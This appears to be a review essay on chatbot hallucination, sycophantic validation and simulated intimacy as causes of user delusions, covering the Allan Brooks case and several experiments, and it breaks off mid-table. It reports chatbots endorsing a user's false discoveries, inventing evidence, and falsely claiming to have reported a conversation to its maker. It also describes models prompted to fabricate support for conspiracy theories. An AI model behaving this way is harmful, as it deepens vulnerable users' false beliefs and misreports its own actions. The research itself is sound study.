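# Hallucination, Validation and Simulated Intimacy in Chatbots as Separate Causes of Harmful User Beliefs

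## The three behaviours and why they are hard to tell apart

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models. López González explains in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that these models learn patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to predict which words are likely to come next. Additional training gets the models to mimic conversation.

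Since 2025, journalists, clinicians and lawyers have described users who came out of long chatbot conversations convinced of something false, for example that they had made a world-changing discovery or that the chatbot was alive. Explanations of these cases usually cite three chatbot behaviours: stating falsehoods, endorsing what the user already thought, and talking like a friend or lover. Each would need a different fix. But the three tend to occur in the same conversation, often in the same sentence, so a bad outcome alone does not show which of them caused it.

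### Terms

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact, such as a wrong date for a battle, regardless of what the user believes. Prediction makes such errors possible because a likely continuation can be false, and prediction alone does not check the sentence against the world. A *fabrication* is a hallucination that supplies invented evidence, such as a test result, a source or an event. In psychiatry, "hallucination" means the experience of seeing or hearing what is not there, but applied to chatbots it always means the program's error, not a symptom in the user. Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin* reports that the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleague Kristoffer Nielbo find the term imprecise and possibly stigmatizing, and would prefer labels for specific errors, such as "hasty generalization", but the term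 remains in use.

*Validation* is a reply that endorses the user's belief, plan or self-image because the user holds it. "Good idea" is ordinary feedback if the idea is good and the chatbot would have criticised a bad one. To tell whether a reply validates, a reader needs to know what the chatbot would have written to a user with the opposite opinion, and this is seldom clear from a single transcript. Validation can also consist entirely of true statements. *Sycophancy* is a model's general tendency to validate, agree or flatter regardless of merit.

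*Simulated intimacy* is language that presents the chatbot as the user's caring friend, partner or conscious companion, such as "I've missed you". It goes further than *warmth*, which is only an empathetic, friendly tone, as in "That sounds exhausting".

These behaviours may cause delusions. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, take their definition of *delusion* from the DSM, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis: "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." A *delusional spiral* is a long exchange in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising. The press mostly uses the term "AI psychosis", but psychosis is a broader condition that also includes hallucinations in the clinical sense and disorganized thought. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*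 reports that the researcher Morrin and his team analysed a set of cases in which people showed clear delusional beliefs but none of those other symptoms. Moore and colleagues therefore use "AI delusions", which refers to a symptom without implying a diagnosis. Even "delusions" may be too strong, since many of the people in the reported cases never had a clinical assessment.

### How the three-part explanation arose

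Before there were any verified cases, Østergaard, of Aarhus University in Denmark, argued that chatbots could set off psychosis in predisposed people. In a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, which PsyPost summarises, he wrote that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, produces a "cognitive dissonance" that could have this effect, especially when the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. He gave imaginary examples, including a person who believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot and another who has devised a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet. His argument includes two of the three causes that people now name, simulated intimacy and validation.

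By 2025 newspapers and magazines were running accounts of real users, and Østergaard published a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (2025). Clinicians began to publish too. *You're Not Crazy*, a 2025 case report, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was in touch with her dead brother through a chatbot. The title repeats the chatbot's reassurance to her. She was also taking a prescription stimulant and, according to López González, had been going without sleep, either of which might have contributed.

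Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes all three behaviours in its summary of work by Moore's group. In this account, a user brings an unusual, grandiose or paranoid idea, and the model affirms it, sometimes helps to build it up, and offers "intimate reassurances" throughout. The model's tendency to hallucinate makes the problem worse. This description is plausible, but it does not include an estimate of how much each behaviour matters, and the related literature contains few tests. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

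In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard says he is "quite certain" that chatbot use can cause delusions in people prone to mental illness, but adds that his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it. In later comments quoted by Healthcare in Europe, he emphasises validation, which he regards as an inherent tendency of chatbots that significantly helps delusions take hold.

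### Eight replies to one claim

Suppose a user writes, "I have found a flaw in all encryption." The invented replies below cover every combination of true or false content with validation or no validation, and each comes in a neutral and an intimate version.

| | Neutral | Intimate |
|---|---|---|
| **True, not validating** | "Nobody can break a one-time pad that people use correctly, and there is a proof of it. So no flaw affects all encryption." | "My love, nobody can break a one-time pad that people use correctly, and there is a proof of it. So no flaw affects all encryption." |
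| **True, validating** | "Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, and experts have missed flaws in trusted ciphers before. Keep going." | "Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, my love, and experts have missed flaws in trusted ciphers before. Keep going." |
| **False, not validating** | "A theorem from 1994 shows that nobody can ever break RSA. Your flaw does not exist." | "My love, a theorem from 1994 shows that nobody can ever break RSA. Your flaw does not exist." |
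| **False, validating** | "I ran your method on a 1024-bit key and it recovered the key in four minutes. The flaw is real." | "My love, I ran your method on a 1024-bit key and it recovered the key in four minutes. The flaw is real." |

A one-time pad is a cipher with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. RSA is a common cipher whose safety rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. No theorem of the kind in the third row exists, so that row shows a hallucination that works against the user's belief. By contrast, the second row shows encouragement that contains no false statement. A chatbot that always worked this way, saying nothing false but selecting the truths that favour the user's view, would be a *factual sycophant*.

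The behaviours can therefore be separated, at least in principle. An experimenter could show different people different cells and compare what they believe afterwards. Cells in the same row differ only in intimacy, but cells in different rows can differ in more than one way. For example, the remark about factoring is true and the fabricated test in the last row is false, but the test is also much stronger evidence for the flaw. No true statement could be as strong, because the flaw does not exist. When the user's belief is false, a chatbot can truthfully endorse the user's effort or talent, but not the belief itself.

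"Your theory is a breakthrough" is a hard case because, when a chatbot says it to the inventor of a worthless theory, it is both a hallucination and validation, and removing the falsehood would also change the endorsement. Changing the listener partly solves this problem. If the chatbot makes the same claim about the theory to a stranger who has no stake in it, the claim is still false but no longer validates anybody. If strangers end up nearly as convinced as inventors, the false information causes most of the belief.

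"I love you and I am conscious" is also hard to classify, because it is both simulated intimacy in its plainest form and, on the usual view, a false claim, or at least one that nobody can support. Moore and colleagues take that view when they label chatbot messages, using one code for a chatbot that *misrepresents* itself as sentient. They code romantic interest separately, which is sensible because a pet name such as "my love" suggests a relationship without stating that anyone feels anything. The intimate column of the grid relies on this distinction, though a strict reader could say that the suggestion is already a falsehood.

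### The case of Allan Brooks

Real conversations fall into more than one cell. Allan Brooks, who runs a recruiting business in Ontario, had one of the best documented. The quotations below come from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which his lawyers filed against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. His lawyers selected them, and the account around them is allegation.

Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. In May 2025, a month after OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, he asked ChatGPT for a simple explanation of pi. It answered, accurately and neutrally, that pi is the distance around a circle divided by the distance across it. Then he remarked that current mathematics seemed a "2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this "an incredibly insightful way to put it", which is validation with almost no checkable content.

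Over the following days, a theory took shape that numbers change over time, and ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics". When asked whether the theory solved many mathematical mysteries, ChatGPT answered that "if we're right in even a partial sense" it might offer a new layer of mathematics. The hedges make this answer hard to call false, but it still validates the theory, and the word "we" slightly suggests a partnership.

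On 13 May Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop. ChatGPT said no and offered as evidence, "You've cracked 1024-bit keys." If the discovery was as empty as the complaint maintains, this reply was a fabrication that also validated his belief. But Brooks had just expressed doubt, and a model that only agreed with its user's latest message would have agreed with that doubt. According to the complaint, he asked for a reality check more than 50 times in four weeks and got reassurance every time, so deference to the user cannot fully explain the replies. Other possible explanations are *self-consistency*, a chatbot's tendency to continue in line with its own earlier messages, and a tendency to give whichever answer is more flattering.

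A ChatGPT message of 19 May shows all three behaviours. Brooks had reported that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied with sympathy ("That hurts, Allan"), presented itself as having witnessed the whole process when his brother had not, and concluded, "This isn't delusion. This is discovery". The sympathy alone would be warmth, but the claim to have kept him company and to know him better than his brother did is simulated intimacy. The conclusion is validation and, since there was no discovery, also hallucination.

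Other messages are harder to classify. When the security agencies that Brooks had warned did not write back, ChatGPT told him that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable". The complaint shows no basis for this claim, so it can fairly be called a hallucination. It was also validation if Brooks already suspected he was being watched, but the complaint reports only that he was growing paranoid.

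After he had stopped believing, he asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the whole conversation of more than a million words, found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it could be true. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that OpenAI told him ChatGPT had no such ability. The fabrication did not support the mathematical belief, but it gave an upset man what he was asking for. On 24 May, ChatGPT combined intimacy with correction in a long consoling message, which conceded that none of it had been real and told the man "You are not weak for being here".

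Adler also ran some of OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that flag messages of a given type, over one conversation containing more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. According to figures reproduced by Tech Justice Law Project, they flagged 83% of these messages for "over-validation", 86% for "unwavering agreement" and 91% for affirming the user's uniqueness. The figures measure how common validation was, but they include no point of comparison and no count of false statements. Because more than four in five messages were validating, few remain that could show what the falsehoods or the companionship did without validation.

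The way the episode ended also leaves the cause of Brooks's belief unclear. The belief began to give way after he described his discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Gemini's answer was accurate and did not validate his claim. Brooks also had not spent some 300 hours with Gemini, as he had with the first chatbot, and Gemini had no earlier praise of its own to stay consistent with. Any of these differences could have weakened the belief. "Delusion" is also an uncertain word for the belief, because one contrary answer shook it, although he had held on to it against his brother's objections.

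People close to the case have therefore interpreted it differently. Nolan reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed to sycophancy. A lawyer behind the suits told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to "emotionally entangle" users. The complaint quotes an email in which an OpenAI support agent wrote that the experience "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors". OpenAI said publicly that it was reviewing the filings and had since improved how ChatGPT answers people in distress.

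### What a separate contribution means

The *separate contribution* of a behaviour is the change in outcome when that behaviour changes and the other two stay fixed. The eight cells of the grid make this exact. Let P(h, v, i) be the probability that a user ends up with a harmful false belief, where h, v and i are 1 if hallucination, validation and intimacy are present and 0 if they are absent. The separate contribution of hallucination for a user who gets validation in a neutral tone is then

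P(1, 1, 0) − P(0, 1, 0).

Hallucination has three more such differences, one for each of the other settings of v and i, and they need not be equal. Brooks had only one conversation, so none of these differences can be calculated from his case.

If the four differences are equal for each behaviour, the causes are *additive*. In an invented example without intimacy, the risk is 1% with neither hallucination nor validation, 3% with hallucination alone and 5% with validation alone. If the causes were additive, the risk with both would be 7%. If it is 20% instead, the causes *interact*. Hallucination then adds 2 points by itself and 15 when validation is present, while validation adds 4 points by itself and 17 when hallucination is present. Removing either one when both are present prevents most of the harm. The 20% can't be divided into a share for each, because 15 and 17 add up to far more than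 20. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a related interaction, in which the user's vulnerabilities and habits of use combine with sycophancy and hallucination. They call the mechanism provisional.

A cause is *necessary* if the outcome never occurs without it. No chatbot behaviour can be necessary for delusions in general, because people had delusions before chatbots existed. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 work on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them. A behaviour could still be necessary in a particular case, if the person would not have formed the belief without it. A *sufficient* cause produces the outcome whatever else happens, which is too strict a standard to be much use here. In an interview quoted in the Tech Justice Law Project's complaint, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of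 hundreds of millions of people who had no relationship with ChatGPT but had got used to its validating them. Altman is not a neutral source, but if even a small part of this is right, validation alone does not reliably produce delusions. A more useful question is whether a behaviour is enough for some users under some conditions, with the other two absent.

The last possibility, that one behaviour may act only through another, causes the most confusion. Suppose intimacy affects belief only because a chatbot playing a loving partner contradicts its user less often. An experiment that holds validation fixed would then find that intimacy contributes nothing, while a company that removed the loving partner would see fewer false beliefs. Both results would be correct. Intimacy might also work by keeping the user in the conversation for more hours. This could happen even if each message contained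 the same amount of falsehood and validation as before, so an experiment with a single short reply would miss it.

### Harms that need no false belief

People also blame chatbots for harm that doesn't require a false belief. A woman may know that the companion on her phone is software and still stop seeing her friends because of it. Writing in *Nature Mental Health*, Dohnány and colleagues list the reinforcement of maladaptive beliefs, the deepening of a perceived relationship and growing social isolation as distinct results of the same feedback loops between chatbots and users. The review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) also has an entry for emotional dependency and excessive reliance on AI, which it links to attachment to the chatbot.

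In Brooks's case, false belief and dependence occurred together. He spent more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, forgot to eat and withdrew from his family, partly because he believed in his discovery. But when he mentioned that he was obsessed from waking to sleeping, ChatGPT answered that this was "obsession in its purest and most sacred form". That phrase endorsed the hours he was spending and had nothing to do with encryption. A study that finds more dependence among users of an affectionate chatbot is therefore evidence about attachment, and whether those users also believe more falsehoods has to be measured separately.

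## What factual errors do on their own

If factual errors can cause false beliefs by themselves, the effect should appear in people who had no prior opinion for the chatbot to validate. For example, someone might ask for a stranger's birthday, get a wrong date and believe it without checking.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

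Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage at which a model learns its patterns from text. Spelling follows such patterns, but nothing about a person's name predicts a birthday. To show what follows, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Take a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. If it sorts a share *e* of them wrongly, then the share of false statements in what it writes is at least

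2*e* − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones. For birthdays it is only 1/364, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. When birthdays are missing from the training text, sorting right dates from wrong ones is little better than guessing, so *e* is close to one half and nearly every date the model writes is false. A related result for rare facts implies that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining.

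Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so it scores about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 50% sure. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and attributing the errors to shared tests is convenient for a developer, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

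Other explanations are compatible with this one, and none of them requires the user to have an opinion. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, though the proof does not imply any particular error rate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the human raters whose judgments guide training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training can reward a plausible invention more than an honest "I'm not sure".

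Error rates depend heavily on the task. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories and rated the factual claims with an automated checker that could search the web. When they told an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, 4.0% of its claims against the theories and 5.9% of its claims in favour were false. Each conversation contained about 12 checkable claims, so this is roughly one false claim in every two conversations. When they asked GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, to promote the theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it mostly argued against the theory instead, and 3.6% of its claims were false. All these percentages come from short debates about conspiracy theories, so the error rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

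### Why people believe a confident answer

Readers usually can't tell from a chatbot's wording that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs are often overconfident and specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

The amount of information also seems to matter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues, most of them with chatbots that tried to persuade them. Chatbots prompted to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for those told only to be persuasive. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. This correlation does not separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of the answers'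 length.

More claims also leave less time to check each one. In Costello's second experiment, GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation, including about a dozen checkable claims, and the median conversation lasted under six minutes. Few people could have looked up more than one or two of those claims. The beliefs of people who trusted AI more shifted further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, and those of frequent AI users shifted less. These results suggest who is likely to be sceptical, but not how often anyone checked.

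Users don't check some errors. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher quoted in MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, points out that people rarely question their own memory. Users may therefore be less likely to doubt a chatbot that misstates what they saw or read last week than one that misstates the news.

### Wrong labels and false memories

The experiment that comes closest to testing error alone involved no conversation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 1,192 Americans 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw an AI verdict and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is TRUE", while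 others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines, with a regression coefficient of 0.71 on the five-point scale, and a wrong explanation added another 0.32. Belief in true headlines fell when the AI called them false. Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. Explanations whose logic did not support the verdict were less convincing for false headlines (−0.35).

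Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. Part of the reason may be that an honest verdict often matches what the person already thinks, so there is less to change.

Validation and rapport were effectively absent. The verdict did not depend on the participant's rating, so any agreement was accidental, and one or two lines of feedback leave little room for a relationship. The explanations isolate factual error less well than the labels do, because some were true statements that misleadingly supported a wrong verdict. The trivia set also had at least one error, since the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true, but flight recorders are orange. The coefficients above come from the headlines, not the trivia.

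The false-memory experiments also involve conversation, which introduces some validation. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 questions, five of which contained false details. One question was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The table gives the average share of the five details that participants falsely remembered.

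| Condition | Feedback on answers | Immediately | After one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions before the memory test | None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | None | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | None | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | Agreement and elaboration | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The form doubled the immediate rate of false memories without endorsing anyone's answers, so misleading questions can create them without validation. The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the form, so moving the same questions into a chat window made little detectable difference.

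The language-model chatbot produced more false memories than the scripted one, but the researchers had prompted it to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. When someone accepted the detail about the car, the chatbot confirmed it, added that the camera had likely filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. That reply contains both validation and new false information, so the rise from 26.8% to 36.4% cannot be attributed to either one alone. Elizabeth Loftus, a memory researcher who worked on the study, says in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that putting a falsehood inside a seemingly unrelated question is a powerful technique, and that feedback on people's answers also affects them. Rapport probably contributed little, although the researchers introduced both programs as police chatbots, which may have given them authority.

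The gap between the language-model chatbot group and the control group shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4 in a week, because people in the control group developed more false memories on their own.

A later experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), included an honest chatbot for comparison. In it, 180 people read an article on a subject such as elections in Thailand, about which few of them probably had strong views. One group got nothing more, one read an honest summary, one read a misleading summary, one discussed the article with an honest chatbot, and one discussed it with a misleading chatbot. People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories.

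Both chatbots held a discussion, so comparing them isolates the effect of falsehoods better than comparing Chan's language-model chatbot with her script. But the two may still have differed in how often they agreed with users or how friendly they were. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that the misleading summary increased false memories, while Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the difference from the control group could have been due to chance. With only 36 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

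### Persuasion with and without accurate claims

Costello and colleagues' experiments were larger and tested the truth of the content more directly, but their participants were not entirely neutral. Each of the 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. A chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, an automated check classified 91% of the theories as false.

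When the researchers allowed standard GPT-4o to invent evidence for a theory, it raised participants' belief in the theory by 11.9 points on average. It lowered belief by about as much (12.9 points) when it argued against the theory. In the example they print, a participant who was 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour became 99% sure.

In the third experiment, with 818 new participants, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.55. Arguments against the theories were about as effective as before.

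The instruction worked partly because GPT-4o stopped arguing for some theories and partly because its arguments for the others were weaker. In 14.8% of the conversations meant to promote a theory, GPT-4o made no real case for it and often argued against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Where GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it raised belief by 7 to 8 points, 64% of its earlier effect. Accuracy alone may not explain this smaller effect, since the theories GPT-4o still argued for may have had more real evidence behind them. The third experiment lacked its own preregistration, so Costello and colleagues label its results exploratory.

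The researchers did not hold validation fixed. A chatbot that argued for a theory was endorsing something the participant half believed, and participants in the first experiment rated it as more collaborative than one that argued against it. Comparing the second and third experiments reduces this problem because the chatbot argued the same side in both, but the amount of endorsement probably fell along with the number of false claims. The researchers also did not vary rapport.

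Accurate claims could also mislead. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations whose claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 11.5 points in the second experiment and 5.12 in the third. GPT-4o stressed suggestive facts and left out context, much as a factual sycophant would, except that it took its side from the prompt rather than from the user.

A fourth experiment compared newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 40.7% of its claims were false. Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points, and 88.6% of its claims were false. The models differ in many other ways, but a higher share of false claims did not guarantee more persuasion.

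Hackenburg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about politics. A model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts (−0.73 points, not statistically significant). This test was weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points. They also found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The most persuasive chatbots did tend to be less accurate, possibly because they made so many claims.

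The two sets of results might differ because some positions have more true arguments in their favour than others. Most political positions have real facts to support them, so a chatbot gains little by inventing more. A false conspiracy theory has fewer, so a chatbot arguing for one loses more when it isn't allowed to invent them.

Hackenburg and colleagues chose the chatbot's position in advance, so the user's views did not determine which side it took. The chatbot's manner varied, but this had limited effects. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added just 0.43 points. Deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, did worse than simply instructing the chatbot to persuade. However, a nine-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor test of the effects of a long relationship.

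The beliefs in these experiments were also not delusions, because they weakened after correction. Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims after each pro-conspiracy conversation, and average belief dropped below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about aircraft trails was only 10% sure after the correction.

### The bromide case

Harm outside the laboratory is harder to trace to an error. The nearest published example is *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who used sodium bromide in place of table salt for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. In the first 24 hours he became more paranoid and began to see and hear things that were not there. Doctors measured 1,700 mg of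 bromide per litre in his blood, when the normal maximum is 7.3.

Too much bromide can cause psychosis. His belief about the neighbour therefore came from bromide poisoning, not from anything ChatGPT is known to have told him. ChatGPT may have contributed to his earlier belief that bromide could replace the chloride in his diet. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

ChatGPT may not have told him anything false, but the doctors had no access to the conversation to check. The man remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors thought probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and mentioned that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. Such an answer could be chemically accurate and still be dangerous to someone who uses it to change their diet.

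He had read about the harms of salt and wanted to remove chloride from his diet, so a reply that helped him do it may also have validated his plan. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not for treating health conditions. Nothing in the case suggests simulated intimacy, but nobody can rule it out without the conversation.

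### False claims about the chatbot's own powers

A chatbot can also be wrong about itself. For example, ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had flagged his conversation to OpenAI. An invented test of an encryption method is another example. Claims of consciousness or love are also about the chatbot, but they raise the separate question of attachment.

Errors of this kind are unusually hard to check. A user can look up a birthday, but only the company can confirm whether a report arrived. People also tend to assume that a speaker knows what it has just done. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that users who know less about AI are more likely to overestimate its authority. But expertise doesn't always protect users, as Steven Adler's question to OpenAI about the Brooks conversation showed.

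Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models get birthdays wrong may also apply to such claims. No training text records what this chatbot did in this conversation, but plenty of text shows helpful people promising to pass a complaint on, so a promise is a likely continuation whether or not the chatbot can keep it. However, the developer can find out what the chatbot did and can do, unlike a stranger's birthday, because its software can record which tools the model has and whether it used them.

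The consequences differ as well. A user who thinks the company already knows about a problem may stop trying to reach a human. When a chatbot reports that a test succeeded, the user gets what looks like independent evidence, which is more persuasive than the chatbot's opinion. The experiments on memories, headlines and conspiracy theories mostly concern the outside world, so they reveal little about how readily people believe what a chatbot says about itself.

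### Why errors alone lack a direction

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the direction in which the false statements would push people's beliefs. Danry and colleagues assigned the wrong labels, Chan and colleagues wrote the misleading questions, and Costello and colleagues told the chatbot which side to argue. Nobody chooses the direction of a chatbot's ordinary wrong guesses. The three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday contradicted one another, so anyone who asked three times would have had reason to doubt them all.

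A delusional spiral requires the user's confidence to keep rising. If a chatbot's errors are unrelated to the user's view, some will support a worthless theory and others, like the nonexistent theorem about RSA, will count against it. A chatbot that hallucinates at random can still mislead people, but its errors have no built-in tendency to keep misleading them in the same direction.

Some errors do consistently favour one belief. A model may repeat a popular misconception because its training text contains it, though this is unlikely to support a theory that one man has just invented. The model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers is a more serious source of bias, since an early mistake that supports the user's belief can lead to others that fit it. Users may also remember the errors they like and ignore the rest.

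The unbroken run of reassurances alleged in Brooks's complaint is hard to explain as random error. If each answer had been an independent coin flip, the probability of 50 reassurances in a row would be less than one in a quadrillion.

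## What validation does on its own: experiments with people

Unlike random errors, validation consistently favours what the user already thinks, so if it changes beliefs at all, it should keep moving them in the same direction. Experiments with volunteers partly support this. People who receive material that supports their view usually become more confident, even when the material is accurate. But most of the shifts are small, and in one large experiment agreeable advice moved people away from their initial leaning.

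### Belief, praise and feeling

People use "validation" to mean several things that a chatbot can do separately. It can endorse a belief ("Yes, that is a real flaw in the cipher"), praise the person ("You notice what experts miss") or acknowledge a feeling ("It must be frustrating that nobody writes back"). Only the endorsement is directly about whether the flaw exists, but praise could still affect the belief indirectly, because someone who thinks he is unusually gifted has a reason to trust his hunches over other people's doubts.

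A chatbot can acknowledge a feeling without endorsing the belief behind it. "It sounds frightening to think that someone is following you" leaves open whether anyone is, while "You're right to be frightened" more or less accepts that someone is. Acknowledgement alone is therefore closer to warmth than to validation, but acknowledgement and validation are easy to confuse in practice, and most experiments vary more than one of these at once.

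### How agreement can pass for evidence

A chatbot can mislead its user without saying anything false if the user mistakes its agreement for independent evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) describe how this happens when a user states a hypothesis and the chatbot picks examples that fit it. The user assumes the examples are a fair sample of the world and counts them as evidence for the hypothesis.

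For an invented example, take a man who thinks it 60% likely that a rule for trading shares works. If the rule works, it should have made money in 80% of past years, and if it doesn't, in 40%. He asks a chatbot how the rule did in five past years. He then revises his belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new data *d*:

p(hypothesis | *d*) ∝ p(*d* | hypothesis) × p(hypothesis).

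Each profitable year doubles his odds that the rule works (0.8/0.4), and each losing year cuts them to a third (0.2/0.6). If the rule doesn't work, a chatbot that picks five real years at random and describes them accurately will typically report two profitable years and three losing ones, which lowers his confidence from 60% to about 18%. A sycophantic chatbot also describes real years accurately, but it picks them as if his guess were true. It typically reports four profitable years and one losing one, so his confidence rises to about 89%.

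The unbiased chatbot draws its data from p(*d* | truth) and the sycophantic one from p(*d* | the user's guess), but the user applies the same formula to both. If he knew that his own guess had determined the sample, he would learn nothing about the rule from the five years and would stay at 60%.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such conversations bring a population no closer to the truth. If 60% of people guess that the rule works and 40% guess that it doesn't, the chatbot tends to make each camp surer of its own guess, and the average belief stays at 60%. This can happen even if nobody is biased or engages in wishful thinking, as long as people wrongly assume that their guess doesn't affect which examples the chatbot offers.

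### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea of a factual sycophant, which also appears in computer simulations, on 557 people recruited online. They adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed each participant the numbers 2-4-6, and the participant had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw three numbers, wrote down their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

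Suppose a participant sees 2-4-6, writes "increases by 2" and rates this guess 70. In one group, the chatbot had instructions to confirm the guess with triples that also fit the true rule, "all even", so it might show 8-10-12 next. Only 96 triples of numbers from 1 to 100 increase by 2 each time, while 125,000 are all even. If 8-10-12 were a random example of the rule, it would be far more likely under "increases by 2" than under "all even". The participant might therefore reasonably raise the rating to 85, even though the guess is wrong.

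Another group's chatbot had instructions to choose triples that didn't fit the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third version showed numbers from a fixed list of random even numbers regardless of the guess, for example 40-6-18. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 without instructions about which triples to choose.

| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, round 1 to round 3 |
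|---|---|---|
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Unmodified GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
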